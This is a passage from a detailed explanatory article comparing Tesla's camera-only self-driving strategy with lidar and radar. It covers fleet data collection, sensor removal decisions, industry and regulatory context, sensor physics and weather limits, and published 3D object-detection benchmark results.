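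Elluswamy's figure of 500 years of driving a day comes to about 130 million miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would occur about 13 times a day in Tesla's fleet, compared with about once every 17 days in a fleet of 4,000 taxis each driving 150 miles a day.

Tesla can't upload all that video, so its cars send only selected clips. Karpathy explained in 2021 that software in customers' cars checks for conditions Tesla wrote, called triggers. Some triggers detect inconsistencies, for instance when the radar and the cameras disagree, when the main camera detects a vehicle that the long-range camera does not, or when a detected object flickers in and out between images. Others depend on the driver's actions, such as braking hard when the network has found no reason to brake. When a trigger fires, the car saves a short clip from all its cameras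 and later sends it to Tesla if the owner has agreed to share data.

Engineers can also request clips of something specific from customers' cars. In 2019, Karpathy gave the example of a bicycle carried on the back of a car, where the network had counted the bicycle and the car as two separate road users. After labelling the clips and retraining, Tesla runs the new network in "shadow mode", where it makes predictions in customers' cars without controlling them. Its mistakes there lead to the next round of triggers.

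Data from supervised miles is less useful for teaching a car to drive alone. When the driver takes over, engineers can't observe what the car would have done next. It might have braked half a second later, or it might have hit a cyclist. They can replay the scene in simulation, but they have to guess how the cyclist would have reacted. Drivers also correct small errors early, so the fleet records few examples of a car recovering from its own mistakes. A network trained only on examples of well-centred cars may not respond correctly once the car has drifted half a metre out of its lane.

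Triggers miss some mistakes. If the network overlooks a piece of black tyre on the road and the driver steers gently round it, no signal contradicts the network and the clip may never reach Tesla. The network also learns little from supervised driving about situations that a driver handles without thinking, such as a police officer who wants to speak to the driver or a passenger who leaves a door open.

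The argument for a large fleet used to count against lidar too, because no company could sell a million cars with a $75,000 sensor on each. That reason no longer holds, since carmakers in China fitted about 2.75 million lidars to passenger cars in 2025 and more than 1.3 million in the first four months of 2026, according to 刘. Eastland says that BYD's fleet supplies 200 million kilometres of driving a day, which is close to the estimate above for Tesla, although not every BYD has a lidar.

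Eastland adds that adopting lidar would make Tesla's billions of miles of camera-only data useless and force it to start again. This overstates the loss, because the cars would still have cameras and the old video would still train the part of the network that reads them. But Tesla would lack video paired with lidar from millions of cars and would have to collect it from new vehicles.

### One kind of sensor and no detailed maps

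The argument for simplicity predates Autopilot, Tesla's first driver-assistance system. In 2013 Tesla considered working with Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo. Musk found Google's combination of lidar and detailed maps too expensive. He also wanted to sell Level 2 systems and improve them, while Google wanted to go straight to Level 4, according to 硅谷101.

Without lidar and radar, a carmaker has fewer parts to buy, calibrate and repair, and a shortage of one component is less likely to stop production. If the network receives only video, engineers also don't have to align data from sensors that record at different moments, from different places and at different resolutions. Tesla adds that sensors can contradict each other, leaving the software unable to tell which is right. However, when a camera fails or can't see, the car has only other cameras to fall back on.

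Musk has also argued that lidar is "a crutch that will drive companies to a local maximum", meaning a solution that no small change can improve even though a much better one exists. In his view, a company that relies on lidar makes fast progress at first and then gets stuck because it never developed proper computer vision. But lidar can't read a traffic light or a road sign, so a company that uses it has to build good camera software too. Waymo, which uses lidar, has not got stuck so far. It had a few hundred cars when Musk predicted at the 2019 event that lidar companies were doomed, and it has more than 4,000 now.

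Detailed maps are a separate choice from lidar, although people often treat them as one. The maps record lanes, kerbs and signals to within centimetres, so the car has the layout of a junction before its sensors detect it. Somebody has to survey every street and update the map when a lane moves. Tesla avoids this cost, which helps it release software across a whole country at once. But a lidar car can drive without a detailed map, and Mobileye builds maps for its customers from camera data alone.

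### Removing radar and ultrasonic sensors

Tesla's cars carried sensors besides cameras for years. In May 2021 the company began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without the front radar, and called the camera-based system Tesla Vision. Electrek reported that Tesla warned buyers of temporary limits on some Autopilot features, including a lower top speed for automatic steering and a longer minimum following distance. According to Hill in *Tesla Model 3, Model Y Ditch Radar To Adopt Camera-Based 'Tesla Vision'*, Tesla started with its best-selling models because they would quickly supply a large amount of real-world data.

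Consumer Reports immediately withdrew its "Top Pick" status from the cars without radar, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to remove its highest award (Krisher, 2021). The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, stopped listing the cars as having automatic emergency braking and three other features. The Institute tested the new system and had dropped its objection by the time Tesla removed radar from the Model S and Model X in February 2022 (Nedelea, 2022, *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X*). Later that year the Model Y earned the highest safety-assist score from ANCAP, the Australasian crash-test programme, according to WhichCar's *Tesla*. Cameras can therefore support good emergency braking in scripted tests, which is an easier task than driving without supervision.

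Tesla next began leaving ultrasonic sensors out of new cars, in October 2022. These sensors help with parking by timing echoes of sound to measure distances of up to a few metres. Tesla said that its occupancy network could replace them, but the new cars temporarily lacked parking assistance and Summon. A camera behind the windscreen can't see the ground just in front of the bumper, so the network had to rely on what the camera saw as the car approached. That doesn't work if someone leaves a shopping trolley there while the car is parked and switched off. Tesla has since put a camera in the front bumper of newer models, including the Model Y it redesigned in 2025.

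In March 2023 the Washington Post reported on the decision to drop radar, drawing on interviews with nearly a dozen former employees and test drivers. Radar was expensive, supply chains were failing in 2021, and Musk was determined to cut costs, according to Just Auto's summary. Some engineers were "aghast". They feared that raindrops or bright sunlight would blind the cameras, and asked a trusted former executive for advice on changing Musk's mind (Carscoops), but Musk overruled them.

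Autoblog (2023) wrote that removing radar led to more crashes. That is hard to establish from the crash count alone, because Tesla was giving its software to many more drivers in the same period, and more miles would bring more crashes with or without radar. The engineers' objection is better evidence of what Tesla knew than of how much less safe the cars became.

Musk's view of radar is more conditional than his view of lidar. He told Electrek editor Fred Lambert, in messages Lambert published in 2025, that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision." He added that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar made the car less safe by adding noise, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*.

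Lambert replied that high-resolution radars were already on sale, but got no answer on that point. Tesla itself seems to have come close to adopting one. In 2023, InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* mentioned reports of a new high-resolution radar in cars with the company's latest computer. Tesla did not go back to using radar for driving. That June it issued a service bulletin for disabling the radar already in some 2021 and 2022 Model S cars, and classed the matter as unrelated to safety (Tesla's *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023)).

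### What other carmakers chose

Tesla was the only major manufacturer betting on vision alone in 2021, according to *Tesla All-In For Computer Vision*. The Chinese carmaker XPeng has since partly followed. Gasgoo's *L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar* reports that XPeng began dropping lidar in 2024 and has repeatedly denied that it will bring it back. Gasgoo calls XPeng's system "pure vision", but the P7+ saloon, the first model in the change, still had radar and ultrasonic sensors. In China the phrase often means only that a car has no lidar.

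Volvo is ending lidar functions on its EX90 and ES90 electric cars because Luminar, its lidar supplier, went bankrupt. The hardware stays in the cars, and Norwegian buyers will receive €1,800 for features that never arrived, IT之家 reports. Volvo will also phase out collecting lidar data from cars already on the road (Ханас (2026), in *Новые электромобили Volvo будут выходить без иновационной опции*). Musk wrote that he had tried to warn the company. The episode supports his point about depending on extra parts, but it isn't evidence of how well the sensor worked.

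The American manufacturer Rivian, by contrast, is adding lidar. It plans to deliver its first R2 cars with lidar to employees in late 2026 and to customers in 2027 (Lambert, 2026). When Rivian announced the sensor in December 2025, it said that lidar would add detailed three-dimensional data and provide a backup in rare situations.

Several established carmakers have also chosen lidar. Hesai's new customers include Cadillac, Geely, Great Wall and the mass-market brand Wuling, according to 禾赛科技's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and Hesai's chief executive says a Level 3 project with Mercedes-Benz is on schedule. In August the Israeli company Innoviz agreed to develop lidar-based perception for motorway driving with a carmaker it described only as one of the world's ten largest (Leggett, *Innoviz to develop LiDAR-based perception stack for highway driving*, 2026).

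Some Chinese models now carry more than one lidar. 刘 describes a Level 3 SUV from Voyah with four and a new Aito M9 with six, including one inside the cabin. Seyond's finance chief told her newspaper that the argument over cameras replacing lidar had been fading since the second half of 2025. His company sells lidars, so he has an interest in the claim, but the orders are consistent with it. One reason is that carmakers in China now offer safety guarantees with assisted driving, mostly on models that combine several kinds of sensor.

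### China's new rules

In June 2026 a false rumour spread in China that the government would require radar on Level 3 cars and lidar on Level 4 cars. The standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and does not name any sensor. Gasgoo read the draft and found that it sets performance requirements: the car must detect things up to 9 metres to either side and at a distance ahead that increases with speed, and must compensate when conditions get worse. The backup systems the standard requires are for functions such as steering, braking and power. A camera-only car can therefore pass if it meets the tests. Ian reached the same conclusion in *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*.

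Passing China's standard may still be harder with cameras alone. Li (2026), in *China's Mandatory L3/L4 Standard for Autonomous Driving*, interprets the standard's strict requirements for detection range and fault tolerance as favouring several kinds of sensor. According to Eastland, the required forward detection range at 120 kilometres per hour is at least 130 metres. A car needs about that distance to stop, assuming a half-second reaction time and firm braking. In the earlier camera's image, a car 130 metres away is 23 pixels tall, which is easy enough to detect in clear weather, but a box 30 centimetres high is hard to detect because it is fewer than five pixels tall.

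Eastland argues that fog rules out camera-only driving, because no camera can see 130 metres when visibility is 50. But a car can slow down in fog, as a person would, which shortens the distance it needs to see. The harder test for a camera-only system is whether it notices in time that it can no longer see far enough.

None of this yet affects the Tesla software now on sale in China, which is Level 2. It comes under a separate compulsory standard that takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*).

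## What do lidar and radar measure, and where do they fail?

Lidar and radar measure distance by timing the echoes of their own signals, so they don't rely on an assumed height for a car or on matching two images. But both record less detail than a camera, and each works poorly with certain surfaces and in certain weather.

### Timing a pulse of light

A lidar calculates distance as R = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the echo's delay, so an echo from 100 metres away returns after about 667 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). To measure that distance to within 2 centimetres, the lidar has to time the echo to within about 0.13 nanoseconds.

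The pulse lasts a few nanoseconds, which makes it around a metre long, so the lidar must time the same part of every echo. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, describes the usual method, in which a circuit records when the echo's strength crosses a threshold. Sunlight also reaches the detector and makes its signal fluctuate. Lowering the threshold lets the lidar detect fainter echoes, but also lets sunlight trigger more false points. Guo sets the threshold at five times the typical fluctuation, which keeps the chance of a false trigger at each comparison below 3 in 10 million. The lidar's maximum range is then the distance at which an echo just reaches the threshold.

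The timing error is about the same however far the pulse has travelled. A clock error of 0.13 nanoseconds shifts the measured distance by 2 centimetres, whether the object is 20 metres away or 200. Distant echoes are fainter and noisier, which adds a little error, but the total is still only a few centimetres. At 200 metres, the pair of cameras in the earlier example would be off by about 17 metres.

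The echo gets weaker with distance. A surface scatters the pulse in all directions, and the share that the lidar's lens collects falls with the square of the distance, so an object at 200 metres returns a sixteenth as much light as the same object at 50. The echo also depends on paint. White cars reflect about 80% of the light and black ones as little as 4%, according to *Quantifying Automotive Lidar System Uncertainty in Adverse Weather* (2025). Manufacturers often state a lidar's range for a surface that reflects 10%. A lidar with a stated range of 220 metres for such a surface would detect a 4% surface only out to about 140 metres. Number plates and rear reflectors return far more light than black paint, so the lidar would detect a black car from farther away when approaching it from behind.

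### How many points land on a pedestrian

A lidar measures in separate directions, and the gaps between them widen with distance. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) used an experimental lidar that measures every 0.1 degrees horizontally and every 0.05 degrees vertically. The table shows how many of its points would land on a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, and how many pixels the pedestrian would fill in the earlier camera's image.

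| Distance | Gap between points (across × up) | Lidar points | Camera pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 9 × 4 cm | about 220 | 1,360 |
| 100 m | 17 × 9 cm | about 56 | 340 |
| 200 m | 35 × 17 cm | about 14 | 85 |

Software can make out a head, a body and legs from 220 points. From the 14 points at 200 metres, it can detect something upright but can hardly tell a person from a post. A lidar with 0.2-degree resolution in both directions would put about 28 points on the pedestrian at 50 metres and only one or two at 200. The finer lidar would put three or four points on the 30-centimetre-high box at 130 metres, which fills fewer than five rows of camera pixels, and those points would also give its distance.

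### Wavelength, eye safety and lidars that measure speed

Most car lidars use infrared light with a wavelength of about 905 nanometres, because cheap silicon detectors can detect it, as *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains. The eye focuses this light onto the retina as it does visible light, so a strong beam could cause damage that the person would not notice at the time. An international safety standard, IEC 60825-1, therefore limits the beam's power. At 1,550 nanometres, the front of the eye absorbs most of the light before it reaches the retina, so the standard allows a stronger beam, which reaches further.

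The extra power helps most in clear air, because water absorbs 1,550-nanometre light more than 100 times as strongly as 905-nanometre light, according to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021). That survey cites comparisons in which 905-nanometre light reached twice as far as 1,550-nanometre light in rain of 25 millimetres an hour, and 60% further in fog. A more recent review, *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, describes 1,550 nanometres as less sensitive to fog. The disagreement may come from differences in fog density. Longer wavelengths pass more easily through haze, when visibility is above 2 kilometres, but the 2021 survey reports that this advantage disappears in fog with visibility below 500 metres.

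A frequency-modulated lidar uses a continuous beam instead of pulses. It works in these steps:

1. The laser raises the frequency of its light at a steady rate.
2. While the light travels to an object and back, the outgoing beam moves on to a higher frequency.
3. The lidar mixes the echo with the outgoing beam and measures the difference in frequency.
4. It divides the difference by the rate of rise to get the delay. If the frequency rises by 1 gigahertz every 10 microseconds, an echo from 100 metres differs by about 67 megahertz.

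An approaching object also raises the frequency of the echo, an effect called the Doppler shift. By alternately raising and lowering the laser's frequency, the lidar can separate this shift from the effect of distance and measure the speed of every point. A pulsed lidar has to compare two scans to estimate speed. If the scans are a tenth of a second apart and each has an error of 2 centimetres, the speed will be off by about 0.3 metres per second, provided the software compares the same part of the object both times.

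Frequency-modulated lidars are also unaffected by sunlight and the pulses of other cars' lidars, but they cost more, according to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*. The survey lists a reported range of 250 metres for dark objects for the Atlas Ultra, made by the American company Aeva.

### How radar measures speed

Modern car radars use radio waves of 76 to 81 gigahertz, with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, and most find distance by the same rising-frequency method. The Doppler shift is 2v/λ, where v is the closing speed and λ is the wavelength. A car closing at 20 metres per second shifts a 77-gigahertz signal by about 10,000 hertz.

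The radar detects this shift by comparing successive echoes. If the car ahead gets 1 millimetre closer between two echoes, the second wave travels 2 millimetres less, about half a wavelength, so its peaks arrive where the troughs would have been. Most car radars can distinguish speeds about 0.25 metres per second apart (*SAFERad*, 2025). *A Multi-Stage Clustering Framework for Automotive Radar Data* (2019) calls radar indispensable for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, because radar measures speed in a single reading.

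The Doppler shift reveals only movement towards or away from the radar. A pedestrian crossing the road straight ahead has almost no such movement of their own, so the radar measures nearly the same speed for them as for a lamp post. A car ahead travelling at the same speed as the radar shows almost no shift. The software has to know its own car's speed to recognise that the other car is moving, as *RaMOD* (2026) points out.

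### Why older radars ignored stopped cars

From a moving car, stationary objects ahead appear to approach at a speed that depends on the cosine of their angle from the direction of travel. If the car is moving at 30 metres per second, a sign straight ahead approaches at 30 metres per second and a wall 60 degrees to the side approaches at 15. *RadarTrack* (2025) uses this rule to separate stationary objects from moving ones, so the difficulty is working out which stationary objects are in the way, rather than finding them.

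Bridges, sign gantries, drain covers and stopped lorries all return strong radar echoes, and radar measures all of them as stationary. An older long-range radar could typically separate two objects only if they were about 4 degrees apart, which is 7 metres, or two lanes, at a distance of 100 metres. Many could not measure height either, so they couldn't tell a lorry in the lane from a bridge above it. To keep cars from braking at every bridge, engineers commonly programmed cruise control to ignore objects that had been stationary since the radar first detected them. As a result, drivers could not rely on cruise control to stop for a broken-down car.

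Imaging radar improves angular resolution by using many more antennas. With N antennas in a row, half a wavelength apart, a radar can separate directions about 2/N radians apart. Each pairing of a transmitter with a receiver counts as one antenna, so the small radar in *RaMOD*, with two transmitters and four receivers, has eight antennas and a resolution of about 14 degrees. Twelve transmitters and sixteen receivers give 192 antennas, which could resolve 0.6 degrees if all were in one row. Designers use some of these antennas to measure height, so around 1 degree is more typical.

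A radar with a resolution of 1 degree can separate objects 1.7 metres apart at a distance of 100 metres. That is enough to tell a stopped lorry from a bridge, or a car in one lane from a car in the next. Musk conceded that this kind of radar would improve on vision alone. Its resolution is still ten times coarser than that of the lidar in the table, and a pedestrian 50 metres away spans less than 1 degree.

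### Lidar in fog

Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength. When visibility is 50 metres, the echo from an object 50 metres away has crossed 100 metres of fog and has 0.25% of the strength it would have in clear air. For an object 100 metres away, the fraction is about one part in 160,000. The droplets also reflect some of the light. If their echo is stronger than the object's, the lidar reports a point in mid-air and misses the object, an effect that *FogDrive* (2026) reproduces in its artificial driving scenes.

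Ikeda and colleagues measured how often fog makes lidar lose an object's echo. They parked one to three cars 10 to 20 metres from their lidar, blew artificial fog in between, and compared each echo with the same scene in clear air. Ordinary lidars keep only the two or three strongest echoes in each direction. In the thickest fog, the real object's echo was among the three strongest for only 34.9% of the measurements aimed at it, and was the strongest for 11.6%. In light fog, it was among the three strongest for 87.1%. Their lidar recorded the whole returning signal, which still contains some of the lost echoes, so better software might recover them. They have not yet published tests of this.

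Fog shortens lidar's range. In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) drove a car with two 905-nanometre lidars through heavy fog on a closed track, towards a stationary car. Across six scenarios, the software first detected the stationary car from 27 to 47 metres away. With a half-second reaction and firm braking, a car has to be travelling below about 50 kilometres an hour to stop within 27 metres. The lidars were an older 32-beam model, so newer ones may reach further.

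The detection software sometimes missed the car entirely or reported one in a patch of fog, and its confidence scores stayed at their usual level, so they gave no warning of the problem. Lee used the fog's own echoes to detect the loss. Echoes from droplets within 3 metres of the car fade faster in denser fog, and a model based on them estimated the detection distance with an average error of 2 metres. A car could use that estimate to choose a safe speed.

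### Lidar in rain, spray and snow

In rain, water on a lidar's window can impair the sensor more than drops in the air. Li, Pao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Automotive Sensor Perception in Rain*, tested a pulsed and a frequency-modulated lidar behind five kinds of cover in a wind tunnel at 50 to 100 kilometres an hour. A car hits more drops the faster it moves, so the light rain in their tests was equivalent to 23 millimetres an hour at the lowest speed and 79 at the highest.

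The pulsed lidar went nearly blind behind covers where water formed clinging, half-round droplets, because each droplet bent the beam like a small lens. It worked much better behind a cover where water spread into a thin film. Droplets had little effect on the frequency-modulated lidar, but a film of water distorted the wave it relies on and sometimes blinded it almost completely. A coating that suits one kind of lidar may therefore be the wrong choice for the other.

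Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office left several sensors outdoors for about two years, facing fixed targets. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* that the lidar's echoes weakened in the heaviest rain and then recovered. In light rain, the strength of the echoes was not clearly related to the rate of rainfall. In fog, echoes from the targets strengthened as visibility improved to about 750 metres, and then levelled off. The published results cover a few chosen days, and the targets were highly reflective, so they don't show when a lidar would fail to detect a pedestrian.

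Spray from a lorry's tyres can reflect enough lidar pulses to look like a solid object behind the lorry. Snowflakes also reflect the pulses. *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* compared recordings of an unchanged scene and found that the average measured distance was shorter in heavy snow, because flakes had replaced some of the points on real objects.

### Surfaces, dirt and colour

Lidar may record a gap where there is a window or a wet road, because glass lets most of a pulse through and a polished or wet surface can reflect it away, so no echo returns. If the reflected pulse hits something else and returns by the same route, the lidar places a false object behind the shiny surface. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes of faults, including mud or insects on the lidar's own window, ageing lasers, worn scanning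 parts and light from other cars' lidars.

Lidar measures how strongly a surface reflects one infrared wavelength, which often reveals lane paint and the outline of a road sign. But it doesn't record colour, and it can't read a traffic light or detect whether the car ahead has its brake lights on.

### Ghosts and weather on the radar

Radio waves reflect well from metal barriers and the sides of lorries. An echo that bounces off a barrier on its way back travels further and arrives from the wrong direction, so the radar detects a car that isn't there, known as a ghost. Ghosts are hard to filter out because they often persist from one reading to the next and appear as several detections close together, according to *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021). Radar also receives much weaker echoes from people than from cars, so a parked van's echo can hide a pedestrian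 beside it.

Fog hardly weakens radar because radar waves are hundreds of times longer than a fog droplet is wide. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) reports indoor tests with a pedestrian dummy in which fog impaired lidar far more than radar, while rain impaired radar slightly more than lidar.

Rain of 10 millimetres an hour weakened the radar's echo from a target 175 metres away by about 30%, according to the trend that Smith and colleagues measured. Rain that heavy occurs only about 30 times a year in Germany and usually lasts a few minutes. At more than 100 millimetres an hour, with some hail, the echo fell to a hundredth of its normal strength and the target almost vanished. Heavy raindrops can also cause false alarms, according to *Development of Low-Cost Single-Chip Automotive 4D Millimeter-Wave Radar*.

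Water on the sensor or the target affects radar too. On one foggy morning in the British tests, the radar echoes weakened steadily, which Smith and colleagues attribute to moisture building up on the surfaces. Li and colleagues report that in heavy snowfall, snow packed on the radar's cover can turn to ice and disable cruise control. When the cover stays clear, radar detects objects in heavy snow better than lidar. *CLOCs-R* (2026) reports that on K-Radar, a set of driving recordings, object detection in heavy snow scored 44.5 out of 100 with radar and 29.7 with lidar.

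*All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates radar "very good" in bad weather and both cameras and lidar "poor". The table compares the three sensors in more detail.

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Estimated, with an error that grows with distance | Measured to a few centimetres | Measured, typically to within tens of centimetres |
| Speed | Estimated from a series of images | Calculated from successive scans, or measured directly by frequency-modulated types | Closing speed measured directly, sideways speed not |
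| Shape | Fine detail in a flat image | Accurate in three dimensions, but sparse far away | Coarse, with a rough outline from imaging radar |
| Colour and text | Both | No colour; some reflective markings | Neither |
| Darkness | Needs headlights or street lights | Works normally | Works normally |
| Glare | Can lose part of the image | Some loss when the sun is close to the target | Works normally |
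| Fog | Loses contrast and range | Loses range and reports false nearby points | Little loss, unless water collects on the cover |
| Rain | Drops on the lens blur the image | Water on the window can nearly blind it | Small loss in ordinary rain, severe in a cloudburst |

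## How far behind lidar are cameras in published tests?

Lidar's distance measurements should help software locate objects. To find out how much, researchers run different systems on the same recordings of real drives, in which people have already marked the objects. The software reports a box for each object it detects, giving its type, position, size, heading and speed, and a scoring program compares these boxes with the marked ones. Engineers call this task 3D object detection. Two widely used public datasets are nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset.

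### What a nuScenes score means

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) presents 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. The detection test covers ten types of object, including cars, pedestrians, bicycles and traffic cones. A detection is correct if its centre is within a set distance, measured along the ground, of the centre of a real object of the same type. The scoring program applies this rule at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

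Detection software gives each box a confidence score. If engineers keep only the most confident boxes, nearly all will be correct, but many real objects will have no box. Keeping more boxes finds more objects but raises more false alarms. Average precision combines both kinds of mistake across the range of cut-offs, and mean average precision, or mAP, averages the result over the ten types of object and the four distance limits. An mAP of 65 out of 100 therefore doesn't mean that the software misses 35% of objects. A pedestrian placed 0.7 metres out of position, for example, counts as a miss at the tightest limit and a success at the other three.

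The nuScenes detection score, or NDS, also includes five average errors, in position, size, heading, speed and attributes (such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing). With mAP written as a fraction,

NDS = (5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − error) for the five errors) / 10

and any error above 1 counts as 1. For example, Ji, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *RoPETR*, reported a camera-only system with an mAP of 0.648 and errors of 0.379 metres, 0.227, 0.248 radians, 0.173 metres per second and 0.125. Subtracting each error from 1 and adding the results gives 3.848, so the NDS is (3.24 + 3.848) / 10, or 70.9 out of 100.

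The five errors cover only detections within 2 metres of a real object. If a system places a car 5 metres too far away, that counts as one missed car and one false alarm, but it doesn't change the average position error.

### How the gap has narrowed

In 2019 researchers proposed a camera-only method called pseudo-lidar. It estimated a distance for every pixel, turned the pixels into a three-dimensional cloud of points and passed the cloud to a detector designed for lidar. Many later systems also converted images into a three-dimensional or overhead form before detecting objects. The table shows nuScenes scores since then.

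| Date | System | Sensors | mAP | NDS | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MonoDIS | Camera | 30.4 | 38.4 | 0.74 m |
| 2019 | Megvii | Lidar | 52.8 | 63.3 | 0.30 m |
| 2022 | BEVFormer | Camera | 48.1 | 56.9 | 0.58 m |
| 2023 | StreamPETR | Camera | 62.0 | 67.6 | 0.47 m |
| 2024 | Voxel Mamba | Lidar | 69.0 | 73.0 | – |
| April 2025 | RoPETR | Camera | 61.9 | 69.0 | 0.40 m |
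| By February 2026 | MV2DFusion | Camera and lidar | 74.5 | 76.7 | 0.25 m |

The best camera-only system was 25 points behind the best lidar system in 2019 and is now about 4 points behind. The 4-point figure assumes that the Voxel Mamba score in *All You Need for Object Detection* comes from the same test scenes as the other scores. Camera-only scores rose about 31 points in six years, and lidar scores rose about 10 in five. RoPETR, a camera-only system, scores higher than every lidar system that entered the 2019 contest.

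Systems that use both cameras and lidar score about 8 points higher than cameras alone. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports 77.2 for its own system, but the mAP and errors it lists work out to 76.3, so the table instead gives MV2DFusion, the best of the single systems in that paper's comparison. Developers can raise any of these scores by running several models, or one model on altered copies of each image, and merging the results. This raises the camera-only RoPETR to 70.9, with the help of larger images, and MV2DFusion to 78.8, so the gap is still about 8 points. These methods also multiply the computing needed, which makes them less useful in a car.

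The newest camera-only result comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose *Foundation4D* (2026) scored 60.9 mAP and 66.5 NDS on nuScenes's 150 validation scenes in October. These figures aren't in the table above because the answers for those scenes are public and developers often use them to tune their systems. On the same scenes, MV2DFusion scored 73.9 mAP and 75.4 NDS, about 9 NDS points higher.

### Where cameras still lose

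The boosted versions of RoPETR and MV2DFusion differ by 7.9 points of NDS, of which about 6.5 come from mAP and 1.4 from position error. They score almost equally on size, heading and attributes. Position error probably explains much of the mAP gap too, since mAP also depends on placing objects within half a metre or a metre. The best camera-only system in the table still places objects less accurately than the best lidar system did in 2019.

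Cameras do surprisingly well at measuring speed. MonoDIS, which had only single images, was off by 1.55 metres per second on average. RoPETR is off by 0.17, slightly less than MV2DFusion's 0.19. This agrees with Tesla's claim that a network with memory can measure speed well without radar. But each average covers only the objects that system found, so a camera-only system that misses more of the difficult ones is tested on an easier set.

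Cameras can beat lidar on objects with few lidar points. In 2019 the camera-based MonoDIS scored higher than PointPillars, a fast lidar detector, on bicycles (24.5 against 1.1) and traffic cones (48.7 against 30.8), though PointPillars scored much higher on cars and pedestrians. Caesar and colleagues explain that a bicycle's thin frame returns few laser pulses and that a cone is easy to recognise in an image. They add that MonoDIS had extra training on rare object types. Lidar detectors have improved since but still struggle with bicycles, with Voxel Mamba scoring 50.8 on bicycles and 86.8 on cars.

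The nuScenes scores don't measure how well a system detects distant objects. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the test includes vehicles only up to 50 metres away, pedestrians up to 40 and cones up to 30. A car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour needs more than 100 metres to stop. The test also leaves out any object that returned no lidar or radar signal, so a camera gets no credit for detecting something the other sensors missed, and the detection can even count as a false alarm.

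The lidar and cameras used in nuScenes are both old. The lidar has 32 beams and a range of at most 70 metres, and the forward camera records about 20 pixels per degree, compared with 35 for the camera in the earlier examples. Better lidars and better cameras would both help most at long range.

### Allowing for errors along the line of sight

The Waymo Open Dataset has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, and its usual score depends on how much the detected box overlaps the real one. In the test that Waymo researchers describe in *LET-3D-AP* (2022), the space shared by the two vehicle boxes had to be at least half of the space they covered together. If a detection of a 4.5-metre car is correct in every other respect, it still fails when it places the car more than 1.5 metres too far away, which is an error of only 2% at 75 metres.

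The researchers noticed that many of the cameras' apparent misses were detections of real objects at the wrong distance. They proposed a score that allows for this, which works in these steps:

1. Draw a line from the camera through the centre of the detected box.
2. Slide the box along the line to the point nearest the real object's centre.
3. Compare the real object with the box in its new position, to check the direction, size and heading.
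4. Accept the match only if the original error along the line of sight was below a set limit, usually 10% of the object's distance.

With a 10% limit, the tolerant score still counts a detection that misplaces a car 50 metres away by up to 5 metres. The table shows average precision for vehicles under the ordinary score, then the tolerant one. SWFormer and PointPillars use lidar, while BEVFormer and MV-FCOS3D++ use only cameras.

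| Detector | Under 30 m | 30–50 m | Beyond 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWFormer (lidar) | 96.0 / 96.2 | 89.5 / 90.2 | 78.7 / 79.7 |
| PointPillars (lidar) | 88.2 / 88.5 | 76.4 / 78.5 | 58.4 / 66.2 |
| BEVFormer (cameras) | 79.7 / 89.7 | 47.2 / 80.6 | 20.5 / 50.1 |
| MV-FCOS3D++ (cameras) | 79.2 / 89.3 | 37.5 / 78.0 | 13.0 / 66.1 |

Over all distances, BEVFormer was 38 points behind SWFormer on vehicles under the ordinary score and 7 points behind under the tolerant one. For pedestrians the gap fell from 64 points to 16. Most of the cameras' disadvantage in 2022 therefore came from misjudging how far away objects were rather than failing to detect them. For vehicles beyond 50 metres, BEVFormer was still 30 points behind under the tolerant score, so it was also missing distant vehicles or misjudging their distance by more than 10%.

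*LET-3D-AP* concludes that cameras may already be good enough to beat lidar in a complete driving system, but its results don't show this. BEVFormer's tolerant score for all vehicles, 82.9, beat PointPillars's 80.7 but not SWFormer's 89.7. BEVFormer was behind both lidar systems on a second score, which accepts the same matches but deducts points in proportion to the distance error. The researchers didn't test any system's driving.

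Whether a 10% error matters depends on the situation. A car that misjudges the distance to a stopped lorry 75 metres away by 7 metres can correct the estimate as it gets closer, because a 10% error at 20 metres is only 2 metres. An overtaking driver facing an oncoming car has less time to correct a mistake. Among the vehicles beyond 50 metres that BEVFormer matched, the average error was only about 2% of the distance, compared with about 0.2% for SWFormer.

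Camera systems have improved on this test too. Waymo's EMMA, described below, found more vehicles than BEVFormer without raising more false alarms. Its advantage shrank with distance, which its developers attributed to its lower-resolution images. Distant objects were still difficult for newer designs such as *CAM3DNet* (2026), which combines features at several scales because faraway objects lose so much detail in an image.

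### Does better detection mean better driving?

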